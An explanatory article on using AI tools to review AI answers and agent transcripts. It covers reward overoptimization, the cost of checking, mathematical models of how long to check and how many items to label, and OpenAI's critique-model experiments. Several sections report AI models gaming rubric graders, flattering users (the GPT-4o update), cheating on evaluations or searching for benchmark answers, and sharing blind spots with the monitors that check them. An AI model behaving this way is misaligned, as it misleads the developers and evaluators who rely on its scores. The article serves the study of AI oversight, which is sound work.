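# AI-assisted review of AI outputs and agent transcripts

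## What review costs and what the tools are meant to save

In AI-assisted review, people use AI tools to check the work of AI systems. That work may be a single answer, such as a summary or a piece of code, or the run of an agent. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and chooses its own next step. Each run leaves a transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A reviewer is a person who judges the answer or transcript, with or without AI help. Reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers and evaluators adopt AI review tools hoping to save reviewers' time without letting more errors through.

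### Why people still check

Developers use human verdicts first for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers fit a second model, called the reward model, to those judgments. They then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this removes the need to ask a person about every output. However, the score is only a proxy for what people prefer.

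*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels cost too much, they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters and fitted proxy reward models to its preferences. They then tracked both scores as training moved the main model away from its starting point. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

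Similar gaps appear when a language model grades answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, with a strong one that agreed 92% of the time. Reward under the weak grader rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The strong grader narrowed the gap but did not close it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing, and the grader could reward the claim. By step 600, all eight sampled answers earned full marks in 41.2% of the prompt groups, so the rubric score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones in those groups.

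*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol that grades the model twice every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole score curve up or down, but it could not make one curve fall while the other climbs, so a growing gap between the curves signals trouble. But the stronger judge is still a model, and the paper acknowledges that the judge's scores are not ground truth.

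At some point the chain needs a gold label, a trusted human verdict used as the standard for judging a tool, a model or a reward signal. (The "gold" models above are stand-ins for such verdicts.) *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human annotation as the most rigorous signal available but says dense human feedback throughout training is infeasible. Two of the researchers therefore split 24 randomly sampled evaluation steps between them and graded the responses by hand, using the same rubrics as their automated reference judge. The judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale. That is close enough to detect a large gap between proxy and true quality, but probably not a small one. The average also doesn't show whether the judge errs most on the answers that training comes to favour.

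Collecting human judgments is of little use if cheaper signals override them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained of flattery. OpenAI says it uses automated evaluations as a proxy for usefulness, alongside spot checks and expert testing. According to the news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the automated evaluations missed the problem and some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because tests with users were favourable. OpenAI attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. The testers had not been explicitly told to look for flattery, so the case is only weak evidence of how well human reviewers would have caught it if they had been looking.

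People also check outputs to test models, because a score alone can mislead. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. The agent may refuse a task it could do, or fail because of a bug in the test. A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if detected cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

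Scoring code can fail too. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) documents a correction to one benchmark's grader that moved a model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Some problems are visible only in the transcripts. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used language models to inspect their logs and found agents that searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task.

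### What a careful reading costs

A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words), according to Transluce, which builds transcript-analysis software. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one AI research run of almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from sub-agents doing work the main agent had delegated. Evaluators collect thousands of transcripts, and the AI Security Institute gathered 6,390 in one early study of cyber tasks.

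The best-documented reading times come from researchers who build test sets. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators with software expertise mark the errors in 148 transcripts, step by step. One pass took 30 minutes for a web-research run and 40 minutes for a software-repair run, and four rounds of verification raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. These times exclude checking facts outside the transcript. In the 63 transcripts with published verification figures, the later rounds changed 5 to 6% of the recorded steps. This suggests the annotations were consistent, but it doesn't show what share of the errors the annotators caught, because the study had no independent standard for counting errors that every round missed.

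For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025), three annotators spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours tracing failed runs back to the decisive mistake, and were still unsure about 15 to 30% of their cases. *MAADBench* (2026) puts that work at roughly 27.5 minutes, or $9.20, for each of 184 transcripts, compared with $38 for each transcript in *TRAIL*. Both prices assume a wage of $20 an hour, which is low for expert work.

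Kapoor and colleagues ran their agents 21,730 times. If each transcript took half an hour to review, a single unverified pass would take one person about 10,900 hours, or more than five working years. Even then, the review might be inconclusive. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

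### Four kinds of tool

The tools take over different parts of the reviewer's job. A critic is a model that reads a task and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model this way on failed web-search runs. The model proposed where each run had gone wrong and gave its reasons, and annotators verified, corrected or discarded the proposals.

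An evidence assistant fetches the material a reviewer needs and leaves the judgment to the reviewer. It might place the relevant paragraph of a court ruling beside each sentence of an AI-written summary of that ruling.

Summary and search tools make a long record easier to navigate. For example, Pilditch and colleagues' Transect software divides a run into labelled phases on a timeline and links each label to the corresponding part of the transcript.

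A scanner is an automated check that uses text patterns or a language model to look for one kind of event in transcripts. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) built a simple scanner that searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. They then discovered that agents also refused in other words.

Reviewers get a judgment from a critic and grounds for making their own from an evidence assistant. Summaries, searches and scanners have a more basic effect because they influence which parts of the record reviewers see at all.

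### Twenty answers, five errors

In an invented example, a reviewer has 20 answers to check, 5 of which contain one error each. Working alone, she spends 6 minutes on each answer and finds 4 of the errors. With a critic, she spends 3 minutes on each. The critic objects to 4 answers, of which 3 are flawed and 1 is sound, and she accepts its judgment every time.

| | Without the critic | With the critic |
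|---|---|---|
| Minutes per answer | 6 | 3 |
| Total time | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Errors caught | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 60% |
| Missed errors | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 1 |
| Errors caught per answer | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Errors caught per hour | 2 | 3 |

The catch rate is the share of real errors that the review finds. A missed error is a real error that remains after the review, and a false alarm is a reported problem that is not real. With the critic, the reviewer misses two errors, one of which she had found without it. She let that answer pass because the critic reported no problem. This is over-reliance, which means following the tool when it is wrong and so doing worse than without it. Accepting the false alarm is another instance.

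With the critic, the reviewer spends fewer minutes per answer and catches more errors per hour, but she catches fewer errors per answer. Which measure should count depends on what happens to the work she has no time to read. If these 20 answers are all there is, using the critic saves an hour and lets one more error through. If another 20 answers, with another 5 errors, would otherwise go out unread, she can cover all 40 in two hours with the critic and catch 6 of the 10 errors, compared with 4 if she works alone.

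Even the two measures that favour the critic can conflict. If she skimmed the original 20 answers at 2 minutes each and caught one error, she would have the best time per answer but the worst yield, at 1.5 errors per hour. Time saved is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the errors missed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which an AI reviewer was told that its drafter was more reliable than it really was. The reviewer saved minutes but passed wrong figures.

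### Three ways to use the same tool

One option is to read the same items faster. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 agent runs with more than 63,000 steps, which made annotating them by hand impractical. A model drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each complete transcript and settled the final labels. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. High agreement is only partly reassuring here, because a shared draft can lead both reviewers to the same mistake. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people supplying gold labels to validate a scanner ideally not see its output first.

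A team can instead keep reading time constant and try to find more errors. In the invented example, the reviewer would still spend 6 minutes reading each answer, and would use the critic's comments as well. If she then caught all 5 errors, the critic would have been worth using even though it saved no time. The annotation procedure in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) was somewhat similar. Annotators received the full transcript of each failed run, along with notes from three different models to help them understand it, and made the final decision themselves.

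The largest savings come from letting a tool choose which items a person reads. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) estimates that three raters need about 35 person-hours to score 100 five-minute voice sessions. It proposes that models judge first, and that people then review two contentious criteria in full, spot-check 10% of the rest and handle escalations. The paper argues that this would make 1,000 sessions a week feasible without more raters. This is a rough internal estimate of time and cost, without a count of missed errors.

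Selection also limits how many errors review can catch. The catch rate is the share of errors the tool forwards multiplied by the share of those the reviewer recognises. If a scanner forwards 3 of 5 flawed answers, a perfect reviewer still catches only 60%. The reviewer can't detect the other two from the forwarded answers, which is why Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to sample items the scanner did not flag. Randomly checking 10% of those items gives each unflagged error a one-in-ten chance of reaching a person.

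### Shared blind spots

The critic in the example may have missed the two flawed answers because of a shared blind spot, rather than the bad luck assumed so far. A shared blind spot is an error that the audited system makes and the review tool also misses, more often than chance would predict. This is plausible wherever the two have similar training, and Dubois and colleagues caution that model graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Adding more judges may not solve the problem, since agreement between models, as Pilditch and colleagues note, does not establish that they are right. How often such errors occur in practice, and whether a reviewer working with the tool still catches them, remains an open question. The time a review takes would not show whether it had missed them.

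## Mathematical models of how much to check

Anyone who reviews AI work has to decide how long to spend on each item and how many items to read. The most explicit model of checking time comes from *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo. He takes the mathematics from the search theory that Bernard Koopman wrote for the US Navy in 1946, and the main contribution he claims as new is applying it to AI. Statisticians have separate methods for deciding how many items people must label.

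### The price of a missed error

Lijo compares two complete workflows, one with a tool and one without, and times each until the worker hands over the finished item. Time saved is the percentage by which the tool shortens the unaided time, so a fall from 60 minutes to 42 is a saving of 30%. Excess missed errors is the share of items finished with the tool that contain an error, minus the same share for items finished without it. An independent auditor checks both sets for errors without knowing which workflow produced each item.

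A tool that saves time and adds no errors needs no further calculation. If it saves time but lets more errors through, the break-even cost of an error shows whether it is worth using:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra missed errors per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks. The tool saves time overall if a missed error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600, minutes to deal with later. In the earlier example of 20 answers, the critic saved 3 minutes per answer and added one missed error, so the break-even point is only 60 minutes.

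Lijo also applies the measure to a published field experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants given the model and an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than the control group, but their rate of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. The break-even cost was about 47 minutes, little more than the 37.7 minutes the control group needed for the whole task.

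The result depends on how well the audit catches errors. If auditors miss the same share of errors in both workflows, the measured excess shrinks towards zero and the tool looks safer than it is. Auditors who use the same AI tool could distort the result more, because they might miss the same errors that the tool caused the reviewer to miss.

### How long to check one item

In the model, a draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it. Koopman's assumption is that search is steady, so each further minute offers the same chance of finding an error that is still there. The probability of having found it within V minutes is then

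s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each extra minute helps less than the one before.

An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, while a missed error costs someone c minutes later. Expected total time per draft, leaving aside the fixed time to request and wait for it, is

V + q · s(V) · R + q · (1 − s(V)) · c

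One more minute of checking adds a minute to this total. It also raises the chance of detection by exp(−V/κ)/κ. Detection saves c − R minutes, but only if the draft contains an error, so the expected saving is

q · (c − R) · exp(−V/κ) / κ

The reviewer should stop when this saving has fallen to one minute. Setting the expression equal to 1 and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ · ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R)

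If q is below q₀, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

Lijo works through an example in which κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses 600 minutes. The threshold q₀ is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If a system errs in 10% of drafts, the reviewer should check each draft for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

The derivation assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs succeed, and that the reviewer knows the true error rate. It leaves out false alarms, which would add repair time without catching any errors.

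### Faster but not cleaner

After V* minutes, the probability that a draft still contains an unfound error is q · exp(−V*/κ). Substituting the formula for V* cancels q and leaves q₀. A reviewer who knows the true error rate therefore lets through the same number of errors whether the system is poor or fairly good. With the values above, the formulas give:

| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Catch rate | Missed errors per 1,000 drafts |
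|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but the people who receive the work see as many errors as before. They see fewer errors only when the error rate drops below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking.

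The catch rate also falls from 92% to 15%, although the reviewer is behaving as she should. A low catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many errors there were.

Faster checking has a different effect, because it lowers the threshold. If a tool halves κ to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer spends 7.9 minutes on each draft from the 10% system instead of 12.3, and missed errors fall from 8.5 to 4.2 per 1,000. For the 1% system, she spends more time checking, 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because errors that took too long to find are now worth looking for. This supports using tools that put evidence in front of reviewers. Lijo lists this as a prediction and hasn't tested it.

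The exponential curve implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, so it cannot represent a blind spot she shares with the tool. Suppose the tool halves κ but also leads her past one error in ten, however long she looks. At a 10% error rate, the same reasoning gives 7.6 minutes of checking per draft and 14 missed errors per 1,000 drafts, compared with 12.3 minutes and 8.5 missed errors without the tool. The catch rate falls from 92% to 86%. This hypothetical tool is worth using if a missed error wastes less than about 830 minutes. It would therefore still be worthwhile at 600, but it would no longer reduce the number of missed errors. Lijo's result about faster checking therefore holds only if the tool speeds up the search without making too many errors impossible for the reviewer to find.

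Inexpensive automated checking may also leave an organisation less able to catch errors later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that decides how much human checking skill to build. When routine checks improve, human skill adds less, so the organisation builds no more of it than before and usually less. Its expected costs fall, but it detects fewer errors if something later disrupts the automated checker. This result is theoretical and isn't based on measurements of real organisations.

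### What happens when the reviewer trusts too much

Suppose a reviewer believes that 1% of drafts contain errors when the true figure is 10%. She checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3. Because she finds fewer errors, she also spends less time on repairs, and her total time falls by about 12 minutes per draft.

However, her catch rate falls from 92% to 15%, so 85 errors per 1,000 drafts get through instead of 8.5. Each error takes 600 minutes to deal with, so the extra errors add about 46 minutes of work per draft. The apparent saving of 12 minutes per draft is therefore a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

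In general, if the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m and still does some checking, the expected loss is

κ · (m − 1 − ln m)

Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it, because extra checking matters less than extra missed errors. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes per draft.

Some of these results depend heavily on the shape of the detection curve. Lijo tried curves on which an error becomes harder to find the longer it has stayed hidden, and others on which it becomes easier. In both cases, checking time no longer rose in step with the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of missed errors was no longer constant. The number also varies if the reviewer stops at the first error she finds instead of reading the whole draft. Missed errors are then 0.84%, 0.77% and 0.60% of drafts at error rates of 2%, 10%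 and 30%, so slightly more errors get through with a better system.

The finding about over-trust is more robust because it holds for any curve. A reviewer who believes errors are rarer has no reason to check for longer, so over-trust can speed up review but can't improve the result. How much worse the result gets, if at all, depends on the curve.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker weighs success against effort, while the institution loses more from a failure than the worker does. In this model, a small difference in checking skill can change which option a worker chooses. A more capable system can lower the quality of a weak checker's work, because it makes handing the task over more attractive. Quality can fall even when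 the worker's beliefs are accurate, and overestimating the system makes this worse.

To show how to estimate the model's parameters from real data, Huang and colleagues used one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using AI, and took about a third less time with AI. In the model, those figures imply that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The researchers present this as an illustration, and one person's 38 cases can't support a broader claim. Experiments on people are needed to establish how common such over-reliance is.

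### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of his predictions on AI reviewers. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and had either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost, which made checking all nine figures worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

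He first fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer only flawed drafts. The reviewer's catch rate was 32% with one lookup (3 minutes at the stated rate), 48% with three (9 minutes) and 100% with nine (27 minutes). As the model assumes, the early lookups raised the catch rate more than the later ones.

He then told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate and let it choose how many figures to look up. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as predicted, but individual reviews did not follow the formula. In 96% of the 120 reviews, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at rates of 10% or more it checked all nine figures every time. No errors got through at those higher rates, because there were few enough figures to check them all.

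In the test of over-trust, the reviewer checked each of 40 drafts under two conditions: told the true error rate of 30%, and told that the rate was 3%. With the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. With the false rate, it made about 7 fewer lookups per draft and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of drafts. If 12 of the 40 drafts were flawed, as the 30% rate implies, its catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. Given the stated times for checking and later work, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

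Adding a warning to the instructions to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. Of 40 reviews, 26 described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Wrong figures passed in 17.5% of the briefs reviewed with this warning.

Across the conditions with a 30% error rate, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where it never looked up such a line, so it failed by checking too little. Because the lookup tool supplied the correct figures from the filings, the experiment could not show whether the reviewer shared the drafter's blind spots.

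The experiment tested one model, not people. The model's instructions stated the costs, and the errors were planted. Lijo fixed his hypotheses before the main run but did not register them externally. He also discloses that he wrote the paper with substantial help from Claude, which is in the same model family as the drafters and the reviewer. The result supports the prediction about over-trust for this kind of automated reviewer but does not test the formula for human checking time.

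### When checking can stop

According to the model, a reviewer can stop checking once the system's error rate falls below q₀. She has to establish that rate by auditing drafts, and a short run of clean ones is weak evidence that the rate is that low. If the error rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts are all clean is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than q₀, she needs enough clean drafts to bring (1 − q₀)^k down to 5%, which is about 3/q₀ drafts.

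For the threshold of 0.85%, this means 352 drafts with no errors. The count applies only to similar tasks, and a new version of the system could behave differently. It also assumes that the audits catch every error. Clean results are no evidence about errors in a blind spot that the auditors share with the system, however many drafts they read.

When the stakes are lower, reviews can stop after fewer clean drafts. In Lijo's experiment, the break-even error rate was 4.5%, which required about 67 clean drafts. One drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so at the experiment's prices, reviews of its work could have stopped.

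Widespread failure takes far fewer audits to detect than rare failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people still understand the research their AI systems produce. If 25% of the audited work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 0.85% would fail, the same chance requires about 540 audits. Seventeen clean audits are therefore good evidence against widespread failure, but almost no evidence that a team can stop checking.

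### How many items people must label

Developers often want to know a system's overall error rate or quality score. A model can cheaply rate every output, but its ratings may be biased. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) treats this as a two-stage sampling problem. An AI judge first rates all N items. People then label n of them, chosen at random with probabilities that the investigator sets in advance. The goal is to estimate the average human label, and the AI ratings only help with that estimate.

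Let f be the AI rating of an item, Y its human label and π the probability that a person labels it. For a simple average, Kim's estimator works out as

estimate = (sum of f over all items + sum of (Y − f)/π over labelled items) ÷ N

Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 60 of 1,000 summaries, or 6%. People then label 100 of the summaries at random, so π is 0.1. They find errors in 10 of these, and the judge had found errors in 7 of the same 100. Dividing the gap of 3 by π gives 30 for the full set, so the corrected error rate is (60 + 30) ÷ 1,000, or 9%.

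*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a closely related method, prediction-powered inference. The paper explains that the AI's bias cancels out in the correction because the AI's average in the human-labelled sample and its average across the other items estimate the same quantity.

Kim's estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it remains valid if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are right. The sampling probabilities are right by design because the investigator chose them. A poor AI judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

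To set the sample size, the investigator first works out n*, the number of human labels the study would need without any AI ratings. She also needs R², the square of the correlation between human and AI ratings, usually from a pilot study. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human labels:

n = (1 − R²) ÷ (1/n* − R²/N)

With a target of 200, an R² of 0.70 and AI ratings for 2,000 items, people need to label only 65. Having the AI rate more items helps less and less, because the number people need to label can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is zero, the AI ratings don't reduce the number people need to label.

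For an error rate of 10%, a sample of 200 still leaves a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points on either side. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that random sampling, though unbiased, gives highly variable estimates when errors are rare. Determining whether a rate is above or below 0.85% will take many more labels.

A pilot can also overestimate how well the judge predicts human labels. If R² is really 0.4 in the example above, 65 labels give the precision of about 106 human labels instead of 200. The estimate is still unbiased, but its margin of error is wider than planned. Kim therefore recommends calculating the sample size with a cautiously low R².

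These savings are in the number of labels, and Kim does not measure reviewing time. The design also does not catch individual errors outside the sample. People who read 65 of 2,000 items see only about 3% of the errors, even if they estimate the total accurately.

### Choosing which items people see

It seems sensible to have people label more of the items that the AI judges badly. In Kim's example of two groups of 500 items, R² is 0.8 for one group and 0.3 for the other. The best allocation needs 94 labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A badly chosen allocation needs 195 for the same precision, but that comparison overstates the benefit, because equal sampling would need only about 101 by the same formula. When the gap between the groups is larger, Kim finds a maximum saving of 12.9% over equal sampling.

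Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on datasets with existing human labels, revealing only the labels for items that each method selected. One simple method sorted items into ten bins by AI score, drew items at random from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels. On datasets of human preferences, this cut the mean squared error by about 7 to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. Adding even the best fixed linear correction of the kind Kim uses removed only another 1 to 5%, because the bins had already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

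They also tried giving fewer labels to bins where the AI's scores implied little uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the AI judge scored the answers in the top bin as almost certainly supported by their cited evidence, but people agreed for only 77% of them. The rule had cut that bin from 25 labels to 5, so people checked fewer answers where the judge was overconfident. Kim's allocation uses the judge's measured agreement with people, which is safer than using its confidence but requires human labels in each group.

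Random selection protects against this problem as long as every item has a known, non-zero chance of reaching a person. Neither the AI judge nor a hurried reviewer can then exclude a whole class of errors from the sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a similar safeguard. In its experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna labels sessions as successes or failures with 81.56% accuracy, and each session has a fixed one-in-ten chance of having its label checked against the true outcome.

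The sample must also come from the outputs that people will use. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies predictive models that pick the most promising design from many candidates. Two of these models had nearly the same error rate in a random audit of candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%. Yet the designs picked with one never failed, while those picked with the other always did. The models made errors on different candidates, and the random audit didn't reveal this difference, but checking the top-ranked candidates did. The same problem could arise when developers audit typical answers from a system but release only those with the highest reward scores.

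Choosing outputs at random for human review doesn't correct for wrong human labels. Kim treats human ratings as the gold standard but acknowledges that they may be unreliable. This assumption is less safe when AI assists the raters. In the example of 1,000 summaries, people found three errors that the judge had missed. If they had seen the judge's ratings first and missed two of those errors as well, the corrected error rate would have been 7% instead of 9%. The advice from Dubois and colleagues to label before seeing a scanner's output applies here too.

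## Experiments with models that write critiques

OpenAI ran the two founding experiments on models that write critiques, one in 2022 with summaries and one in 2024 with code. The company has since replaced the models it used, so the rates at which errors were caught are out of date. The designs are still useful because later trials similarly compare people who review alone with people who read a critique first.

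### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a longer text. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

The model learned by imitating people. Labellers wrote questions about passages and answered them, and the researchers trained a model on those answers. Labellers then criticised the model's answers. After a new version had learned to write critiques, labellers judged which of them were valid and helpful. The researchers trained the final model on all of this data together, including about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of helpfulness, so it could write an answer, criticise it and score its own critiques.

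Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write answers and critiques, so they expected the critic to be able to detect any mistake that the answering model could detect. It seems just as likely that a mistake the model can't detect when answering will also be missed in its critique. The researchers also found signs that the model could detect some flaws without stating them.

In the experiment, labellers reviewed summaries of passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked without critiques, while others saw up to eight that a model had generated at different temperatures (a setting that controls how much a model's output varies by chance). Software removed duplicates, ranked the rest by the model's own helpfulness scores and displayed those scores. Labellers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then edit it, but they edited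 only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

The answers came from three sources: the model, a labeller answering honestly, and the same labeller writing a misleading answer with a hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers judged each kind of answer with and without critiques, which made six conditions. Each question had six labellers as reviewers, one per condition, and none had seen the passage before.

Reviewers reported flaws in 54% of the model's answers when working alone and in 78% when given critiques. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Reviewers may have noticed more real flaws or accepted invalid critiques. The model always wrote a critique, even if the answer was perfect, so reviewers had many chances to accept an invalid one.

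The misleading answers are a better test because their writers knew where the flaws were. Each writer checked whether reviewers had found the planted flaw and judged whether the reviewers' critiques were valid. Reviewers found planted flaws 45% of the time with model-written critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The writers judged 71% of the reviewers' critiques valid when reviewers had seen model-written critiques and 73% when they had not.

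Reviewers with help wrote 0.96 valid critiques per answer, compared with 0.62 without it. The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed, which implies that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. With help, reviewers found more flaws at every level of severity, but the largest increase was in minor flaws, and the researchers thought some of these were nit-picking. Even with help, reviewers missed 55% of the planted flaws.

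Reviewers given critiques also contributed fewer points of their own. They listed about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone, but they copied about as many from the model as an unaided reviewer listed in total. They therefore wrote up about half as many flaws themselves as an unaided reviewer did. They might have found some of the copied flaws anyway, so this doesn't prove that they searched less carefully.

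Reviewing took only slightly longer with the critiques, because reviewers had more to write. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit and told reviewers to take enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, so reviewers had little reason to stop early. The task also took at most about ten minutes, which left little time to save. Since the catch rate rose and the time barely changed, reviewers caught more planted flaws per hour.

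### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code rather than summaries, using reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The model, CriticGPT, was from the GPT-4 family. It read a request and an answer, quoted parts of the answer and commented on what was wrong with each. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with that text, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. CriticGPT also exaggerated how serious other issues in the code were.

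The researchers wanted to train the critic on human ratings of critiques. However, critiques of ordinary answers are hard to rate. Raters may not notice what a critique has missed, may struggle to verify obscure claims, and may favour a critique for its style. Many answers also contain no serious error. They therefore paid contractors to plant bugs in answers, so that raters would know of at least one problem that a good critique should mention.

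The training went as follows:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if she had caught it in a review. She was asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs harder to find.
2. The contractor compared three model-written critiques with her own description of the bug. She rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how good it was overall.
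3. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used its scores to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

The planted bugs seem to have been essential. Critics trained only on critiques of unmodified code did far worse in automated tests. Raters had agreed less often about those critiques, which probably made the reward model less reliable.

CriticGPT then used a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to choose a critique. The procedure starts by inserting the marker that opens a quotation, so the model has to quote some code and comment on it. The model writes four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. The procedure then adds another opening marker to each of these, and the model writes four continuations of each, or eight in total. After two more rounds of eight, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The procedure selects the one with the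 highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the procedure favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a reward score of 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 against 0.9. With λ at 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 against 1.6. The researchers tried four settings, which produced about two, three, four and five comments per critique, and normally used the one that gave four.

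### More bugs found, more false alarms

Controlling length matters because critiques with more comments catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues compared this trade-off for critic models, people, and people working with critic models. They used two sets of code, one with planted bugs and one with natural errors that ChatGPT had made and a rater had already caught. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average. Neither set included natural errors that people had missed, which are the ones reviewers most need help finding.

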